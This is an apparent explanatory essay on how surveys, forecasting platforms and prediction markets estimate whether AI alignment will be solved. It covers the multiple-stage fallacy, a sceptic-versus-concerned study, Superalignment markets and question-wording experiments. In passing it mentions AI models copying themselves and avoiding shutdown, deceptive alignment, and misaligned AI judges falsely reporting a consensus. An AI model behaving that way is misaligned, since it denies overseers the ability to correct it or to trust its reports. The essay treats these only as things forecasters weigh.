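The reviewer put the probability of the whole argument at 0.4%, far below Carlsmith's 5%. Bensinger, who ran the survey with two questions about catastrophe, objected that even Carlsmith's estimate was much too low. It implies 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, which Bensinger thought was a lot of confidence to have against a claim that seemed likely to him. He suspected the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone splits a claim into many steps and ends up with too low a probability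 for the whole.

Forecasters can make this mistake in several ways. They may be reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability. Six premises at 90% each give a total of 53%, but six at 80% give only 26%. They may also estimate the probability of a premise without assuming that the earlier ones are true. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment will be much harder, a 60% chance of high-impact failures if it is, and no chance of them otherwise. The chance that both happen is 30%. If she instead multiplies 50% by her overall chance of high-impact failures, which is also 30%, she gets 15%. Multiplying the probabilities also leaves out any catastrophe that could happen even if one of the premises is false.

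Carlsmith accepted that such errors were possible, but he did not think they were a reason to stop splitting claims into parts. A single estimate can hide how many things have to go right or wrong. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, both as an argument that the catastrophe will happen and as one that it won't. The second version is a useful check because avoiding catastrophe can also require several things to go right. One concerned participant in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues made the same point: "Non-extinction looks conjunctive".

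In reply to the worry about missing scenarios, Carlsmith argued that almost any catastrophe caused by misaligned, power-seeking AI would involve high-impact failures and disempowerment. The premises most likely to be false in such a catastrophe are those about incentives and difficulty. For example, people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity or deploy a misaligned one by accident. He doubted that such cases account for more than half of the risk, so on his view the product of the premises' probabilities could be too low by a factor of about two.

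Good Judgment asked the superforecasters directly whether the product of their premises differed from the probability they would otherwise have given. As a group, their overall estimate of 1% was five times the product of their median premises. This does not prove that multiplying misled them, because multiplying medians can produce a total that nobody believes. Suppose three forecasters judge an argument with two premises:

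| Forecaster | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The forecasters' median probabilities for the two premises multiply to 1%, but their median probability that the argument is true is 9%, even though no one in the example has made a mistake.

Splitting the argument also forces people to judge vague intermediate steps. The reviewer found high-impact failures hard to estimate separately from disempowerment, because a trillion dollars of damage might come from a financial crash, a pandemic or a bad economic policy, and these imply very different kinds of misalignment. The reviewer would have preferred to estimate disempowerment directly.

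### Questions that would change people's minds

The premises show where people disagree, but not what evidence would bring them closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, studied this in April and May 2023 by pairing 11 people concerned about AI risk with 11 sceptics. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued and held video calls. The median time spent on the project was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 hours for the concerned participants.

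The sceptics and the concerned participants hardly converged. The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe. Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

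Several concerned participants gave the difficulty of alignment as one of their best arguments, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. One, under the alias Stella, pointed out that many competent people had made a fairly large effort and very limited progress, which is evidence about how much effort alignment requires. Another, Riley, argued that AI systems will very probably not want humanity to exist unless people direct them towards a "very narrow and delicate target", which is closer to a claim that alignment fails by default.

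The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts. Together with the research team, they produced about 250 ideas, and the team turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what their probability of catastrophe would be if the answer were "yes". Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the figures for "no" from those estimates.

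Of the five questions that mattered most to the concerned group, four were about alignment or dangerous AI abilities and one was about war between major powers. Two of the four were versions of the same question, so the table gives three, along with a lower-ranked question about language models. The figures are the concerned group's medians, starting from a 25% chance of catastrophe.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
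|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say that their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 has halved | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Expert evaluators conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild" | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| A "theoretical in-principle solution to the alignment problem" exists that most people who have thought carefully about it agree should work | 5% | 2% | 24% |
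| A language model never describes violence, whatever the input, and still performs well at a wide range of tasks | 10% | 8% | 24% |

A theoretical solution would lower the concerned group's forecast the most, to 2%, but the question about the researchers ranked higher. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the answer would change a forecast on average, on a logarithmic scale. An example in percentage points shows the reason for the order more simply. Suppose a participant starts at 25% and gives the answers in the table for "yes". If she thinks a solution has only a 5% chance, not getting one raises her forecast to just 26%, so the average change is about 2 points. If she thinks the researchers have a 20% chance of changing their minds, her forecast falls by 19 points when they do and rises by about 5 when they don't, for an average change of nearly 8.

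The 2% figure suggests that these participants expected people to use a solution if they had one, whereas some of Bensinger's respondents feared that developers would apply a solution badly or not at all. But most participants seem to have answered for a world where a solution appears, rather than estimating the solution's own effect. In such a world, alignment has probably turned out to be easier than they expected, and governments and companies may also have taken it more seriously. Experts chosen by the concerned side would also decide whether the solution counts, so the answers partly measure the group's trust in those experts.

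The question about the five researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) measures trust even more directly. They might halve their estimates because alignment had become easier, but also because governments had slowed the development of AI. The second reason is plausible, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their own forecasts during the project cited policy responses. The most informative question for the sceptics was also about people like them, namely whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

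The question about copying, resources and shutdown is about what AI models can do, and a model could have all three abilities without any tendency to use them. Concerned participants disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, others were reassured that evaluators would have caught the problem in time, and a few expected the two effects to cancel out. This disagreement is probably why the group's median hardly moves, although individual members would have changed their forecasts.

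Participants first answered a slightly different version of this question in about ten minutes, and the concerned group's median chance of a "yes" was 40%. They later had about an hour for the version in the table, and the group's median fell to 25%. The drop might come from the wording, the extra thought or the discussion in between.

The language model question, which sounds like one about content moderation, also required "robust theoretical reasoning" that the model would never describe violence. Several concerned participants said this reasoning would reassure them because it would mean that researchers understood how such models work.

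Most of these questions made no difference to the sceptics' forecasts. Their median probability of a theoretical solution by 2030 was 5%, the same as the concerned group's, but their estimate of the risk was 0.10% whether or not one appeared. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the five researchers would not have changed their forecasts. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so he would have no reason to change his mind if they changed theirs.

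Sceptics also tended to distrust arguments with many theoretical steps, and wanted to see AI systems do something dangerous first. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this difference might come from the positions themselves, because sceptics can point to the lack of precedent, while anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, which usually takes several steps. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever needs them. Bensinger objected to Carlsmith's total for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that dividing an argument into steps makes its conclusion look less likely than it is.

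## Prediction platforms and markets on whether alignment will be solved

Statements from five named researchers would settle the question that mattered most to the concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. Public forecasting sites use similar methods, because nobody can directly observe whether alignment has been solved. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy, and the site combines their answers into one forecast. On Manifold, users trade shares for play money called mana. A "yes" share pays out if the market settles "yes", so its price is an estimate of the probability.

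On both sites, a forecast estimates how somebody will settle the question under its resolution criteria. For example, if a market on whether it will rain tomorrow depends on a rain gauge under a tree, sensible traders will bet on the gauge's reading, and the price will be lower than the chance of rain because the tree may keep the gauge dry. Questions about alignment usually depend on an expert's opinion or a company's announcement.

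### The control problem before weak AGI

The control problem is an older name for the problem of keeping very capable AI systems from acting against people's interests. It is a little broader than alignment, since developers might solve it by confining a system instead of aligning it. In *Will the control problem be solved*, Metaculus asked forecasters whether this would happen before the creation of "weak" AGI, a single system that passes four tests, including a Turing test and problems from an American college entrance exam. The median answer from 212 forecasters was 1%, and the mean was 4.5%. Since half of them answered 1% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 8%.

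A forecaster could give such a low figure because she thinks the problem is very hard, or because she expects weak AGI to arrive too soon for anyone to finish the work. In 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weak AGI was September 2027. The criteria for "solved" might also be so strict that good methods fail them, for instance by requiring a method to work for AI of any capability. Or the experts might never agree that a method works, even if it does.

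In the invented example below, each forecaster has only one of these doubts. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps in the row have gone well, and multiplying the four gives the forecast.

| Main doubt | Researchers find a method within 20 years | They find it before weak AGI | It meets the criteria | Judges accept it in time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is hard | 2% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 1% |
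| AGI comes soon | 90% | 2% | 80% | 70% | 1% |
| The criteria are strict | 90% | 80% | 2% | 70% | 1% |
| Nobody will certify a solution | 90% | 80% | 70% | 2% | 1% |

Three of the four forecasters think researchers will very probably find a method within twenty years, yet all four answer 1%. If governments delayed AGI by ten years, the forecaster who expects it soon would raise her figure a great deal, and the others would hardly change theirs.

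There is little sign of such a change in the real forecast. It was already 1% in September 2024, when forecasters expected weak AGI in April 2028, about three and a half years later. So the very short time now remaining can't fully explain the low forecast, although three and a half years is also short for a problem of this kind.

Forecasters might also disagree about which systems a solution has to cover. In *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence*, Haifisch asked Metaculus users whether a superintelligence that only answers questions would be developed before a general one, and 149 forecasters gave this a 77% chance. Someone who would accept a safe way of using such an oracle has an easier standard than someone who wants a method for systems that act on their own.

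Humanity could avoid a catastrophe even if the control problem question resolves "no". Weak AGI may be too limited to be dangerous, researchers may solve the problem afterwards, or companies may get by with imperfect precautions. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. The two forecasts come from different groups, but anyone who agrees with both expects humanity to survive for some time without a solution.

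A question with a later deadline can still get a low forecast if nobody knows what a solution would look like. *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved* (will_aldred, 2024) allowed an extra five years for a solution, and 44 forecasters put the chance at 11%. Philosophers seldom agree that a philosophical problem is solved, so much of the doubt may be about whether anyone could certify an AI's competence at philosophy.

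### Whether OpenAI will announce a solution

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". The Metaculus question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* uses the same phrase and a deadline of June 30, 2027. The forecast was 2% with 199 forecasters, and 1% in June 2026 with 218.

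The date of AGI matters less for this question because the deadline is fixed, and the outcome depends on OpenAI's own announcement of success. But OpenAI might claim success wrongly, or it might have an adequate method and decline to call it a solution, perhaps for legal reasons. Another company might also solve the problem first.

A forecaster who thinks alignment is easy could therefore have several reasons to answer 1%. Suppose she gives an 80% chance that present methods would be good enough for a superintelligence. She thinks OpenAI has a 10% chance of becoming confident of this by June 2027, since it has no superintelligence to test them on, and that it would then have a 12% chance of announcing it in words strong enough to settle the question:

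0.80 × 0.10 × 0.12 ≈ 0.01

### What share of experts will be satisfied

In Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025), forecasters predict the share of experts who will consider the alignment techniques of that time "sufficient". In March 2025, the median from 25 forecasters was about 30%. The 30% is a predicted share of experts, not the probability that someone will solve alignment.

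The spread of the forecast is more informative than the median. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that fewer than 18% of the surveyed experts would be satisfied, and a 25% chance that more than 50% would be. The second figure is quite hopeful compared with the 1% forecasts, although those came from different people forecasting different things.

Whether alignment techniques are "sufficient" depends on what they are used for. An expert in 2029 might, like Leike, give different answers for the systems then on sale, an automated researcher and a superintelligence. She might also think that the techniques would be enough if companies used them carefully, but that companies won't. If a survey asks only whether techniques are "sufficient", her answer depends on which of these she has in mind, and the forecaster has to guess how several hundred experts will interpret the word.

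The definition of "expert" matters about as much. Suppose that in 2029, 60% of alignment researchers at AI companies and 15% of those elsewhere consider techniques sufficient. The survey result would be 24% if a fifth of respondents work at companies and 51% if four fifths do. So a forecaster who knew what everyone in the field would think could still be wrong by 27 points if she didn't know whom the survey would reach.

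Who counts as an expert also changes with the state of the problem. If techniques improve greatly, some satisfied researchers may move on to other subjects while the worried ones stay. The share of satisfied experts could then stay low because the field had succeeded. Most of AE Studio's respondents, a self-selected group of specialists, did not think that research was on track, although they were not asked about sufficiency.

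The forecast was about 24% when 14 people had answered, and 31% in July 2025, when 33 had. By June 2026 it had fallen to 20%, according to Metaculus, although only four more people had answered. With so few forecasters, a few revised answers could explain most of the fall, so it is weak evidence that informed people have become more pessimistic.

### Whether Yudkowsky would be satisfied

Manifold users opened markets on the Superalignment team. One of them, *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky*, drew 108 traders. A user called jcb chose Yudkowsky as the judge, and the market would settle "yes" if he believed that the team had met its goal by July 5, 2027. It would settle "no" if the team dissolved, reorganised or moved to research unlikely to lead to a solution, unless he thought it had already succeeded.

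Before the outcome was known, a trader called Martin Randall asked whether the "core technical challenges" were those that Yudkowsky saw or those that OpenAI saw. He gave the example of a safe pivotal act, a single decisive use of AI that prevents anyone from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky might consider this a technical challenge, while OpenAI might call it political and leave it off the list. jcb replied that Yudkowsky's view counted. Randall then suggested that the market might already settle "no", since OpenAI was working on the challenges as it saw them. jcb refused, because the clause about changing direction was meant for a team that turned away from alignment.

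The choice between OpenAI's reading and Yudkowsky's could change the price greatly. For example, a trader might give the team a 40% chance of completing OpenAI's list and, if it did, a 5% chance of having also met Yudkowsky's additional demands. She should then value a "yes" share at 40% on OpenAI's reading and 2% on Yudkowsky's. One trader couldn't think of any uncertain market that deserved a lower price, which may have been a judgement about alignment, OpenAI or Yudkowsky's pessimism.

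In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team. Joshua, a trader who had bought 10,000 mana's worth of "no", asked jcb to settle the market. jcb had hoped to hear from Yudkowsky directly, but accepted one of his retweets as sufficient and settled "no" on May 20. A retweet is poor evidence of what someone thinks about a technical result, but this mattered little here because, once the team was gone, the only open question was whether Yudkowsky thought it had already succeeded. Randall had also asked what would happen if Yudkowsky died. jcb planned to cancel the market in that case, so even a complete solution would not then have produced a "yes".

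### What counts as a significant breakthrough

Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* had a lower target. A breakthrough had to be roughly as significant for alignment as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, was for deep learning. The question covered results announced before 2027, and its creator promised not to bet because deciding the outcome would be subjective.

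The creator's examples of a breakthrough included:

- finding the part of GPT-3 that does addition, showing how it develops in training, and editing it to add or remove specific errors
- solving polysemanticity, the tendency of single units in a neural network to respond to several unrelated things, which makes networks hard to understand
- detecting deceptive alignment in a language model, which means finding a model that behaves well in training for the sake of other goals, and identifying when this develops

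The market's traders questioned this standard. One wrote that he would have bet on "yes" from the title alone, but that the comparison with the Transformer set a very high bar. He expected the team to report at least one advance it considered extremely important, but none as big as the Transformer. Someone asked whether any existing work would have qualified, such as Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles, and another participant replied that none of the works named quite did. One trader doubted that understanding how GPT-3 adds numbers would count as an alignment breakthrough, although it would be impressive. Traders could therefore judge by the title, the comparison or the examples, and the price averages over whichever standards they used.

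Finding deceptive alignment would help researchers study the danger, but it would also confirm that the danger is real. A trader could therefore buy "yes" because she expected alignment to be hard in this way.

The market settled "no" on May 17, more than two and a half years before its deadline, under a clause covering the dissolution or reorganisation of the team. It would have settled the same way if alignment were trivial or impossible. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, went to Anthropic, and a breakthrough there would not have counted. Before the settlement, a price of 20% could have come from a trader who expected the research to fail, or from one who rated the research highly but expected OpenAI to close the team.

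### What OpenAI and Anthropic will say

Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align a superintelligence before 2030* resolves "yes" only if OpenAI claims to have the techniques already, or if its leadership unanimously says it is at least 95% confident in a plan to develop them along the way. If senior leaders disagree, or if the company only thinks its methods are a good enough bet to try, the market resolves "no". OpenAI could therefore put its chance of success at 90% and build a superintelligence without the market resolving "yes".

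The price was 21%, with 12 traders. Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align* is a market on the opposite statement and covers 2028 to 2030. It resolves "yes" if OpenAI says it hasn't solved the problem but hopes to do so in a few years, provided that no other leader disputes this. Its price was 23%, with 24 traders.

Both markets settle "no" if the leaders stay silent or openly disagree. The two "yes" prices add up to only 44%, which implies at least a 56% chance that OpenAI would make neither statement in a form that counts. These prices mostly measure how companies talk. The 21% doesn't necessarily mean that traders were pessimistic about alignment, because the price for the opposite statement was only 23%.

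Rules like these can also become outdated. Both sets refer to OpenAI's Superalignment team and give Ilya Sutskever as an example of a leader whose opinion matters, but the team no longer exists and Sutskever has left the company. Whoever settles the markets will have to decide how to interpret those passages.

The market *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* has a similar problem, because traders gave a 29% chance that Anthropic won't make a qualifying statement. If it does make one, the other prices imply a 79% chance (56 out of 71) that it picks the intermediate scenario, 15% for the optimistic one and 6% for the pessimistic one. These conditional figures are closer to a forecast about difficulty, but only as Anthropic will describe it.

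Two more rules affect their meaning. Only Anthropic's first qualifying statement counts, even if the company later changes its mind. The question is also mostly about the technical side of alignment, so the market would settle on the optimistic scenario if Anthropic announced that fairly simple techniques were enough, even if its overall forecast was bleak because it feared misuse or expected other developers to skip the safety work.

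### Questions from 2026

Some recent markets were settled according to the opinion of the person who created them. In Manifold's *In 2025, will I believe that aligning automated AI research AI should be the alignment community's focus*, the price was once 52%. The creator settled it "no" in January 2026 while still calling the subject very important, because a "yes" required believing that the largest share of the field should work on it. The 22 traders were betting on how one person ranked priorities, which is closely related to what the AI Impacts question about value measures.

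Other questions measure how much effort people put into safety. One Metaculus question asked whether a leading AI lab would have no internal safety team. By June 2026, the part of the question covering 2026 had resolved "yes", an outcome forecasters had earlier given a 67% chance. The result matters for the chance of solving alignment, because labs without safety teams presumably do less safety work, but it doesn't change how hard the problem is.

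The wording of a Manifold (2024) market on a survey result caused problems in 2026. A user called DismalScientist had opened the market on whether the median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes would exceed 5% in the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Six days before closing, a bot account asked whether the 2023 round counted. If it did, the market would settle "no", because the median in that round was exactly 5%. DismalScientist decided to wait for the 2024 round and extended the deadline. A participant also asked which of the survey's framings applied, since they produce very different answers. Bensinger's prediction about his colleagues also had trouble with a threshold at a round number.

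FutureSearch's *Will AI fall significantly out of alignment with human needs and goals*, a 2026 forecast, gives a much higher number: a 59% chance that misalignment will cause measurable, systemic damage to society by 2046. Its definition of misalignment is very wide and includes systems that optimise a poor substitute for what people want, concentration of power, the erosion of democracy and large-scale deliberate misuse. An AI that faithfully helps a criminal would count, though it is aligned with its user in Christiano's sense.

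Other parts of the criteria push the figure down. The harm must be directly attributable to misalignment, and researchers, governments and international bodies must broadly agree about it. If AI remains "broadly beneficial", the answer is "no" even after serious damage. FutureSearch expects people to dispute the cause of any such harm and blame misuse, negligence or institutions instead. The 59% therefore reflects both a low bar for what has to happen and a high bar for recognising it, so readers can't use it to work out how likely alignment is to fail in any narrower sense.

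### Explanations for a good outcome

In the most active of these markets, Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, 559 traders have bet on what the reason will be, assuming the outcome is okay. "Okay" means that existing people don't die or suffer other awful fates, and that the future has at least 20% of the best value it could have had. The table gives shortened versions of five of the options, most of which Yudkowsky wrote.

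| Reason for the okay outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| A simple recipe works, such as training a model on human data and then training it to be kind | 17% |
| Alignment is easier, less dangerous and quicker than Yudkowsky predicts, so the leading developers' effort is enough | 15% |
| AI systems do the alignment research for people | 13% |
| Humanity coordinates to delay powerful AGI for a long time | 7% |
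| Humanity delays AI and makes a tremendous effort, and solves alignment first | 5% |

The 15% is not the probability that alignment is easy. It is the probability of that explanation given an okay outcome, and easy alignment makes an okay outcome more likely. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is easy. She expects an okay outcome nine times out of ten if it is, and one time out of ten if it is hard:

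(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

A trader could think alignment is probably hard and still be right to bet at 79% that an okay outcome would be due to easy alignment. Similarly, the 5% for a tremendous effort doesn't show that traders think effort is useless, because they may think people are unlikely to make one.

The option also compares alignment with Yudkowsky's expectations, so it might fit a world where alignment is slightly easier than he predicts but still harder than most researchers expect. Several options overlap, since a simple recipe that works would also show that alignment is easier than he predicts. Yudkowsky warns in the description that dividing an outcome into many versions can make people give it too much total probability. One option, priced at 3%, is a joke about this mistake. Prices this low may partly reflect traders' amusement or neglect.

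A smaller Manifold market, *If a huge alignment effort is part of the reason*, is about whether a huge alignment effort that contributes to a good outcome will involve something other than deep learning. "Huge" means a willingness to give up two years of lead in AI capabilities for the sake of alignment. Training Anthropic's Opus model on human feedback to support good values would not count, because alignment would be an optional addition to a capabilities project. This threshold is much clearer than "special effort", and surveys about failure by default could use it. But only four people have traded, at a price of 58%.

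### A market with AI systems as judges

A solution could also be an agreed plan. Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* is about whether, a year after AGI arrives, leading researchers and leading AI systems will have agreed on how to keep further development safe. The creator intends to have three leading AI systems judge whether at least 90% of the leading developers have agreed on a clear plan, as detailed as the Apollo programme's was two years before the moon landing.

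The plan counts as safe if two thirds of well-informed people think its benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and there is little reason to expect that delaying AI for more research would reduce the danger. This standard does not require alignment to be solved for good, which may be one reason the price is 35%, far above the 1% on the control problem. It also applies after AGI rather than before it. The gap may mean little, since there are only ten traders.

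If the AI systems asked whether AI is safe are misaligned, they may have a motive to report a consensus that doesn't exist. The market's creator plans to check their answers against discussions among human experts and against prediction markets, where he would expect forecasts of doom to have fallen if the answer is "yes". The second check is partly circular, because traders who expect a "yes" would also lower their forecasts of doom, and some of them may hold shares in this market.

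### Long waits and few traders

Market prices are more reliable when traders have more reason to correct them. Suppose a trader thinks an option in the market on okay outcomes is worth 30% and can buy it at 15%. She expects to double her mana, but the market can run until 2200, and if she has to wait that long, doubling over 174 years is a return of 0.4% a year. She would do better with almost any bet on next month's news, so the price can stay wrong even if many people know it is wrong. She could sell earlier if the price rose, but then she would be predicting what other traders will do instead of the outcome.

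The creator of Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060* first settled every option as "not applicable", which returns the stakes, and planned to settle them properly in 2060. One option was that a company's efforts solve the core problems of alignment. Returning the stakes lets people take part without tying up their mana for decades, but it also removes most of the penalty for a careless answer until 2060.

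The market on Anthropic's statement has had seven traders and about 135 mana of trading. Manifold gives every new user 1,000 mana, so one newcomer could trade more than all seven combined. *AI Doom Markets*, a forum post that collects markets of this kind, notes that many of them aren't liquid, so small trades can move their prices a long way. A price of 4% for the pessimistic scenario in such a market might reflect only one person's opinion.

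Forecasts on Metaculus avoid the problem of tied-up money, because users risk only points. But points give users little reason to distinguish between small probabilities. A common scoring rule penalizes a forecast by the square of its error. If the control problem question settles "no", someone who answered 1% loses 0.0001 and someone who answered 5% loses 0.0025, although the second person thought a solution five times as likely. Judging which of them was better calibrated would also take many similar questions, and the control problem question will settle at most once.

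### Being right about a catastrophe

Someone who correctly bets on human extinction can't collect. A trader who thinks extinction has a 20% chance should therefore still sell "yes" shares at any price above zero, because she keeps the proceeds if humanity survives. The price will fall towards zero whatever traders believe. Points on a forecasting site are also worthless after extinction, so the 1% forecast for extinction within five years of AGI is less reassuring than it looks. Some forecasters surely give their honest opinion anyway.

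Markets on whether alignment will be solved have a milder bias in the opposite direction. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 30% chance that researchers solve alignment in time, in which case everyone survives. If they don't, she thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone dies. Her mana is useful to her only in the futures where she survives, which make up 65% of the total:

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 0.30 / 0.65 ≈ 0.46

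She should pay up to 46% for a "yes" share, although she believes the chance is 30%. This bias can't explain the low forecast for the control problem, because it would raise the forecast. It is probably small there anyway, since the question can settle when weak AGI arrives, before a catastrophe has had time to happen.

Some market creators cancel the bet if the outcome is bad. The market on a huge alignment effort does this, which avoids the bias but leaves traders who expect disaster no way to express that view. *AI Doom Markets* also lists a market on whether an AI that wipes out humanity would settle the relevant markets correctly.

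A private bet can get around the problem if the sceptic pays first. Suppose a sceptic gives a worried friend $1,000 today, and the friend promises to return $3,000 in ten years if people are still around. Ignoring interest, the friend expects to gain only if she puts the chance of catastrophe above two thirds. Even someone who puts it at an alarming 30% should refuse these terms and ask for better ones. The sceptic also risks not being repaid, since a friend who expected catastrophe may not have saved the $3,000.

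## Experiments and interviews on how respondents read the questions

A limited search found no experiment that varies the meaning of "hard" in a question about alignment, though one may exist outside the best-known surveys. Such an experiment might ask one random group how likely alignment is to fail without special effort and another how much work alignment would take, then compare both sets of answers with replies to the usual question. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on the wording of questions about timelines and extinction, and from interviews in which AI researchers explained why they reject the argument that alignment is a problem.

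### Every task or every occupation

The AI Impacts team gives different versions of some questions to random groups of respondents. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 people when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 people the same about every occupation. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do this for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116.

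The forecasts for when machines will be able to do every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was 104 years in 2022 (2060 and 2164) and more than 60 years in 2016.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two versions got different answers, but they suggest several explanations. Only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks, or they may have forecast adoption despite instructions not to. Those who got the version about occupations also had to make forecasts for four jobs first (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name an occupation they expected to be among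 the last to be automated. A surgeon's work may seem harder to automate than the tasks people imagine when they read "every task".

This last explanation matters most for alignment. In the difficulty question, respondents compare alignment with "other problems in AI" and choose those problems themselves. If the survey team had first asked them to think about household robots, alignment might have looked easier by comparison, just as thinking about surgeons may have made full automation look further away. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of surveys in AI research, lists priming by earlier questions among the method's known limitations. The alignment questions always come in the same order, with importance before difficulty, and respondents who have just called a problem very important may be more likely to call it hard.

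The size of the gap between the automation forecasts is a weaker guide to how much different readings of "hard" would change answers, because the scales differ. A date can move by a century, while an answer on a five-point scale can move by at most four steps. Still, the five meanings of "hard" differ from one another much more than the two nearly equivalent descriptions of automation that produced forecasts decades apart.

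### Years or probabilities

The team also varied how it asked about dates. People asked for a year put the 50% point for every task 17 years sooner than people asked for a probability. Each person gave three answers, either the years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90% or the probabilities for periods of 10, 20 and 40 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

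Someone with consistent beliefs who thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening within 20 years would answer "20 years" when asked for the number of years and "50%" when asked for the probability. Yet *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the format changed the answers to every forecasting question in the 2016 round and in the pilot studies before it. Other forecasting studies had found the same effect but no clear evidence about which format is more accurate, so the team gives the two equal weight.

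The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. If one survey had used only the first format and the next only the second, the gap could have looked like a large change of opinion.

This effect probably applies to forecasts of when researchers will solve alignment, but it can't apply directly to ratings of difficulty, which involve neither dates nor probabilities. Forecasting platforms usually fix a deadline and ask for a probability, and this format produced later dates in the AI Impacts surveys. A forecaster who gives alignment a small chance of being solved by 2035 might, without changing her view of the problem, name a fairly early year if asked when the chance would reach 50%.

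### Three wordings of extinction

In 2023, each respondent estimated the probability of one of three events, all of which end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and time limit | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no time limit | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
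| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Loss of control is one of several ways AI advances might cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave higher answers on average. The groups contained different people, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but chance would produce a difference this large between the means in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 round found a difference in the same direction (20.5% against 15.7%), but that result is less certain because the groups were smaller.

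Naming a cause may help people imagine the event, which makes it feel more likely. Some respondents may also have read "human inability to control" as a condition and estimated the chance of extinction if people can't control AI. A reader suspected that some of Bensinger's respondents made a similar mistake.

The mean was only 1.8 points lower with the time limit, a difference that could be chance. Respondents may expect nearly all of the risk to fall within a century, or they may pay little attention to time limits.

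The same respondents divided 100% among several possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, far below the 16.2% for extinction from AI advances. These means seem inconsistent, because extinction and permanent disempowerment should both count as extremely bad. However, both questions had a median of 5%, and Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent. Having to leave room for the good outcomes may have reduced the highest answers.

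Both effects plausibly apply to estimates of the probability of misalignment. People asked for the chance that "AI systems hide their real goals from their developers" may give a higher figure than people asked about misalignment in general, even though hiding goals is only one form of it. People asked to divide 100% between aligned, partly aligned and misaligned systems may give misalignment a lower figure. Neither effect shows how people interpret "harder".

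### A change of definition that made no difference

Some changes in wording have no measurable effect. When the team added work on bias to the examples in its definition of safety research, the average answers with and without it differed by only 3% of a standard deviation (p = 0.564). If the wording had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time.

The experiment had 1,329 respondents in about equal groups, so it could have missed a small effect but probably not one larger than about 14% of a standard deviation. The result is therefore good evidence that this one example hardly mattered. It is weaker evidence about definitions in general, because the original list already gave respondents four other examples to think about, and many may have counted bias as a safety problem anyway.

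Adding an example to a long definition of alignment would probably also change answers little. Replacing "this problem" with a particular part of Russell's argument, such as a system's tendency to protect itself, would change what respondents rate, so the null result is no reason to expect similar answers to that version.

### Percentages or odds

The largest known effect comes from Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with superforecasters and experts on the risks from June to October 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 2023). They also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%.

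In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the team first gave examples of probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from AI was now 1 in 30 million:

0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000

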